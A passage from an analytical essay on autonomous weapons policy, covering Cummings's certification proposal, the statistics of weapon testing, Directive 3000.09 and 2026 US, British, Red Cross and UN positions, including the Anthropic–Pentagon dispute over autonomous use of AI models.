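This objection is weaker against the ship's gun, which aims at incoming objects rather than people, although it may mistakenly target something with a crew. The case of the vehicle chosen by a pilot is harder to judge. The pilot decided to attack the truck and its driver, and software carried out the attack after the link failed. If the pilot saw the driver two seconds before the strike, the decision to kill him was still plainly the pilot's. After ten minutes without a picture, the truck may have a different driver, in which case the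 software made the decision to kill him.

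## Certification, human control and what governments require

In each of those three cases, the decision depended on the machine's error rate, and someone has to certify that rate before the weapon enters service. Campaigners and many governments would rather keep a human in control of every use of force. Cummings wants people to prove that a weapon is reliable enough before letting it act on its own.

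### Cummings's case for certification

In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Cummings objected to "meaningful human control", campaigners' term for the control people must keep over a weapon. It could mean that a person launches the weapon, perhaps from 4,000 miles away, which she thought hardly meaningful. It could also mean that a person watches the weapon until impact and can call it off, but people under time pressure often do this badly. The version in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019) ends by calling the concept "illusory".

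She supported this with two incidents. In 1994, American F-15 pilots patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the controller talking to the fighter pilots did not know this. People were in control throughout, and one investigation counted 130 contributing human errors. In 1999, the US Air Force bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with a satellite-guided weapon, killing three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates.

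Cummings concluded that human control is most meaningful when people decide in advance what to attack and under what conditions. She proposed two levels of certification, in which a senior decision-maker certifies that the target is legitimate and engineers certify that the weapon can identify and engage it better than a human could in similar circumstances. In her view, the Tomahawk cruise missile already met the engineering standard for fixed, well-mapped targets, but no weapon that relied on machine learning met it for moving ones. She thought that if one ever did, armed forces would be obliged to use it.

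The Belgrade bombing only partly supports her argument. A perfectly certified weapon would still have hit the embassy, because the people who approved the target made the mistake. Certification moves human judgement to a calmer time and place, but this helps only if someone uses that time to check the target's location.

Cummings's other reason, which she gave in 2026, is that weapons move too fast for people to oversee them meaningfully. This is true of an incoming missile, but a drone may circle for half an hour before it picks a target, and a planned strike on a building can wait. In those cases an army can require both a certificate and a person's approval.

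### How many trials a certificate takes

The 3/*n* rule from earlier sections shows how much testing a certificate needs. If a weapon attacks the wrong thing with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through *n* trials without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually take as their upper limit the value of *p* that would make a clean record only 5 per cent likely:

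(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials, all without error and under the same conditions. If the weapon makes one mistake, testers need about 4,700 trials, and if it makes two, they need about 6,300.

A good weapon will often fail such a test. If its true error rate is 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. For a 90 per cent chance, its error rate would have to be about 1 in 28,500. A supplier whose weapon fails will be tempted to make a small change and try again, which makes it more likely that a bad weapon will eventually pass. A weapon with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 passes 5 per cent of the time, so it has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

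Cummings's standard also involves comparing the machine with people, so people have to go through the same trials. If people are wrong 10 per cent of the time and the machine 5 per cent, testers need about 430 trials with people and 430 with the machine for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, testers need about 4,700 with each.

Testers can check a weapon's perception without firing it, by flying the sensor and its software past real vehicles and recording what the weapon would have attacked. Firing 3,000 Tomahawks would cost about $3 billion, at roughly $1 million each.

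### Test ranges and novel situations

Cummings wants governments to build physical ranges for such tests, share the cost with companies, and agree on common test methods through the UN and NATO. She argues that a system that learns from data cannot mature in simulation alone. A simulator reproduces only the glare, dust and other conditions that its programmers include. She points to the driverless cars, whose most common kinds of crash emerged only on real roads.

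However, those cars' faults appeared on public streets, and a test range is a more controlled setting. The staff choose the vehicles, and nobody there is really fleeing or trying to surrender. A team playing the enemy can invent decoys, but a real enemy has more time and a stronger motive. The experience with cars therefore supports continuing to monitor weapons after they enter service as much as it supports building ranges.

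No set of tests covers every novel situation. Suppose a share *q* of the encounters in a war are unlike anything in the tests. A clean record provides no information about these, so in the worst case the weapon gets all of them wrong, and the upper limit on its overall error rate is about

(1 − *q*) × 3/*n* + *q*

If *q* is 1 per cent, 3,000 trials without a failure give a limit of 1.1 per cent, and 3 million give 1.0 per cent. Adding more trials of the same kind soon does little to lower the limit.

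Testers can estimate *q* if the war resembles the tests. According to a formula that Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised, the chance that the next case will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of cases. If 30 kinds of situation each turned up once in 3,000 trials, about 1 per cent of further encounters would be of a new kind. An enemy who has studied the tests can make the true share much higher.

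Cummings admitted in 2019 that engineers did not know how to test learning systems for errors, especially in unforeseen conditions. So nobody could issue the certificate she demanded for weapons used against moving targets. She opposed a ban on autonomous weapons, but her standard in effect banned these ones until somebody worked out how to test them. A narrower certificate is possible now if it covers only stated conditions and the weapon stops whenever it leaves them. The conditions must be ones a simple instrument can check, such as location or darkness.

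### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get the operator's input before continuing.

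Senior officials review a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service, although the Deputy Secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need, as Breaking Defense explained. Supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attack are exempt from the reviews, which is consistent with the arithmetic for the ship's gun.

The directive comes closer to requiring certification than to requiring human control over each attack, but it sets no maximum error rate. Tests must give officials "sufficient confidence", and an official might feel confident after 30 trials without an error, a result compatible with an error rate of nearly 10 per cent. The drafters knew that unfamiliar situations could cause failures. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a list of causes of failure, apparently from the 2012 version, that includes decoys and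 "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a rapid update if the revision compressed testing or curtailed human judgement. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised text appears to have become public by mid-November.

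Trump's order defines *reliability* as performing as required "under given conditions", and *robustness* as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones for which the system was not intended. Trials in clean conditions can establish reliability but not robustness. The order also calls for standard testing methods within 120 days and for an AI test range, if Congress funds it. But the range is part of a plan for computing facilities, so it may not be the physical kind that Cummings wants.

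These reviews can miss software that proposes targets for people to approve if nobody classes it as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain, from the sensor feeds to the decision to strike, as a weapon system. If public reports are right, certifying the missile would not have prevented the strike on the school at Minab, because an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data. Three Democratic senators cited those reports in September, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, which adds that the senators' material does not independently establish the claim.

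### Fewer testers and faster approvals

In January 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would become an "'AI-first' warfighting force", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). It has meanwhile been reducing its capacity for testing. Cummings wrote in February that the US government had significantly cut its AI testing workforce, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office responsible for operational testing by two-thirds. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, but the division that helps teach staff the department's principles for responsible AI had filled only three of ten authorized posts by February.

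The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of these projects, some of which were at an early stage. Six had identified risks in using their system in operations, and four said their system's requirements did not align with the principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The sample is small, but without monitoring, faults that the tests missed could go unnoticed.

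Officials have reason to hurry, since delay can also kill. On 28 September Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of weapons against drones. Commanders must now weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and officials will give interim approval when tests point to low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported that Hegseth reissued the memo in November. Weighing the two risks resembles the comparison of *m* × *E* with *d* × *D* in the previous section, and it makes sense for defence against drones. However, everybody can see a delay, while an error rate stays unknown until somebody pays for the trials. With fewer testers, officials will tend to underestimate the risk of using the weapon.

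In June a Senate committee proposed stricter rules in its draft of the annual defence bill. The bill would make the directive's reviews a legal requirement, require weapons to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and set up a repository of failures and near misses. Such targeting records might have shown whether AI played a part in the 2024 strikes in Iraq. The bill would also make the operational test office responsible for checking weapons in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon wants to cut that office's budget. Congress had not passed the bill by 17 November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

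### The proposed bar on generative AI

In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings (2025) argued that nobody should use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, to control, direct or guide a weapon until engineers can model and predict its *hallucinations*, which are false outputs stated as fact.

In her 2026 paper, Cummings supported her doubts by writing that OpenAI's GPT-4 reached at best 53 per cent on spatial reasoning tasks, and that generative AI could not reliably do mathematics, use common sense about the physical world or check its own work. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models have overtaken it. GPT-6 Astra's results on the grid games of ARC-AGI-3 show far better reasoning about grids than Cummings described, although they are not comparable with the 53 per cent because the tests differ. Her claim about mathematics is also dated, since the leading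 models now solve research-level problems, though they may still get routine calculations wrong. Her doubt about self-checking has held up better, at least for small models. One that Ferdous tested stayed confident in severe darkness, where most of its answers were wrong.

Cummings's condition concerns whether engineers can predict a model's errors, so a model that is right 99 per cent of the time could still fail it. The case for the bar therefore does not depend on these figures. But "predicted" can mean that engineers must foresee each individual error, a standard that no image classifier or human pilot would meet. If they only have to predict how often errors occur in given conditions, the bar amounts to her ordinary demand for certification.

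There is still a reason to treat generative models more strictly. A classifier with three labels can be wrong about a truck in only two ways, while a generative model can report a truck that does not exist, misread an order or draw up a plan that nobody asked for. Testers therefore have many more kinds of failure to look for, so a temporary ban is reasonable until they have a convincing way to test these models. Cummings objects to a general ban because the same AI runs household devices and aircraft route planners, but that objection does not apply here, since a government can forbid a use without forbidding the technology.

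The bar might also miss some of the danger. The senators' letter mentions a report, also unconfirmed, that US forces called off an interdiction because intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific may have contained an AI hallucination. If the report is true, the model had only contributed to a document that people read and acted on, and was not controlling a weapon.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

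A similar argument about reliability led to a public dispute in 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement in February that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough for this. He did not reject such weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence.

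The Pentagon has also denied that it uses AI in this way. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that in June an official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does "not autonomously select or strike targets" and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If so, the two sides were arguing about future permission, not current practice. Future permission still mattered because, in the targeting doctrine it revised in April, the Pentagon envisages AI that "initiates actions with human monitoring" and states that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

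Trump sided with the Pentagon in his June order, which instructs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), reads the order as ending contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is a little narrower, since it applies to companies with a repeated pattern of conduct contrary to the order's policies, and agencies can grant waivers of up to a year. In September the three senators called the Pentagon's treatment of a leading AI vendor, which they did not name, "harassment".

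Each side has a reasonable claim to decide whether the model is reliable enough. The company knows how the model was trained and where it fails, but it may know little about the mission. The Pentagon knows the mission and answers to elected leaders, and it does not want a supplier to have the power to withdraw a tool soldiers rely on. Cummings argued in 2019 that both industry and the armed services should bear the burden of proof, and that the government should stop shielding weapon manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents. By that standard, a manufacturer that doubts its product should decline to certify it, and a buyer who disagrees should produce test results. Neither side appears to have published an error rate for a model that selects targets, so outsiders cannot judge which is right about reliability.

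### Britain, the Red Cross and the United Nations

Other governments have mostly written rules about the human's role. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares their wording. The British armed forces require "appropriate human oversight", which the Ministry of Defence explains as meaningful control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A government could argue that such wording lets a person choose only the area and type of target and leave the rest to the weapon. The British argument for dropping human target selection is that adversaries will not keep to it. This argument concerns the disadvantage of delay and provides no evidence that the machines perceive well enough.

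At the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, states decide by consensus. In 2018 they agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. ESIL's *Filling the Empty Box* observes that agreement ended there, and that even supporters of meaningful human control differed on what it requires. In September 2025, 42 states jointly called for such control. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty banning weapons that operate without it, as it proposed in *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*.

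A rule requiring human control can permit a weapon with less reliable perception than one it forbids. An army would comply if an officer approved every shot proposed by the detector on the road, even though only 16 per cent of its alarms were correct. The army would break the rule by using a weapon that acted alone, even if that weapon had passed 3,000 varied trials. People who object to delegating killing at all would consider this the right result, but the rule does not make the officer's decisions more accurate.

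The International Committee of the Red Cross comes closer to matching autonomy to perception. Since 2021 it has recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and any that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limiting the types of target, the area and duration of use, and the situations of use, such as to those without civilians present. These limits confine weapons to places where perception is easier, so they are useful even when nobody knows the exact error rate. The recommendations would allow an autonomous gun to defend a ship at sea but would forbid an autonomous drone that targets a person in a town, however accurate the drone became.

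If British ministers drop the requirement for human target selection, they could instead require tests showing that a weapon makes fewer wrong attacks than the soldiers it replaces before they permit it to choose targets. They would limit that permission to a stated task and set of conditions, and withdraw it whenever the weapon's software changed. The current British and NATO wording would not oblige them to do any of this.
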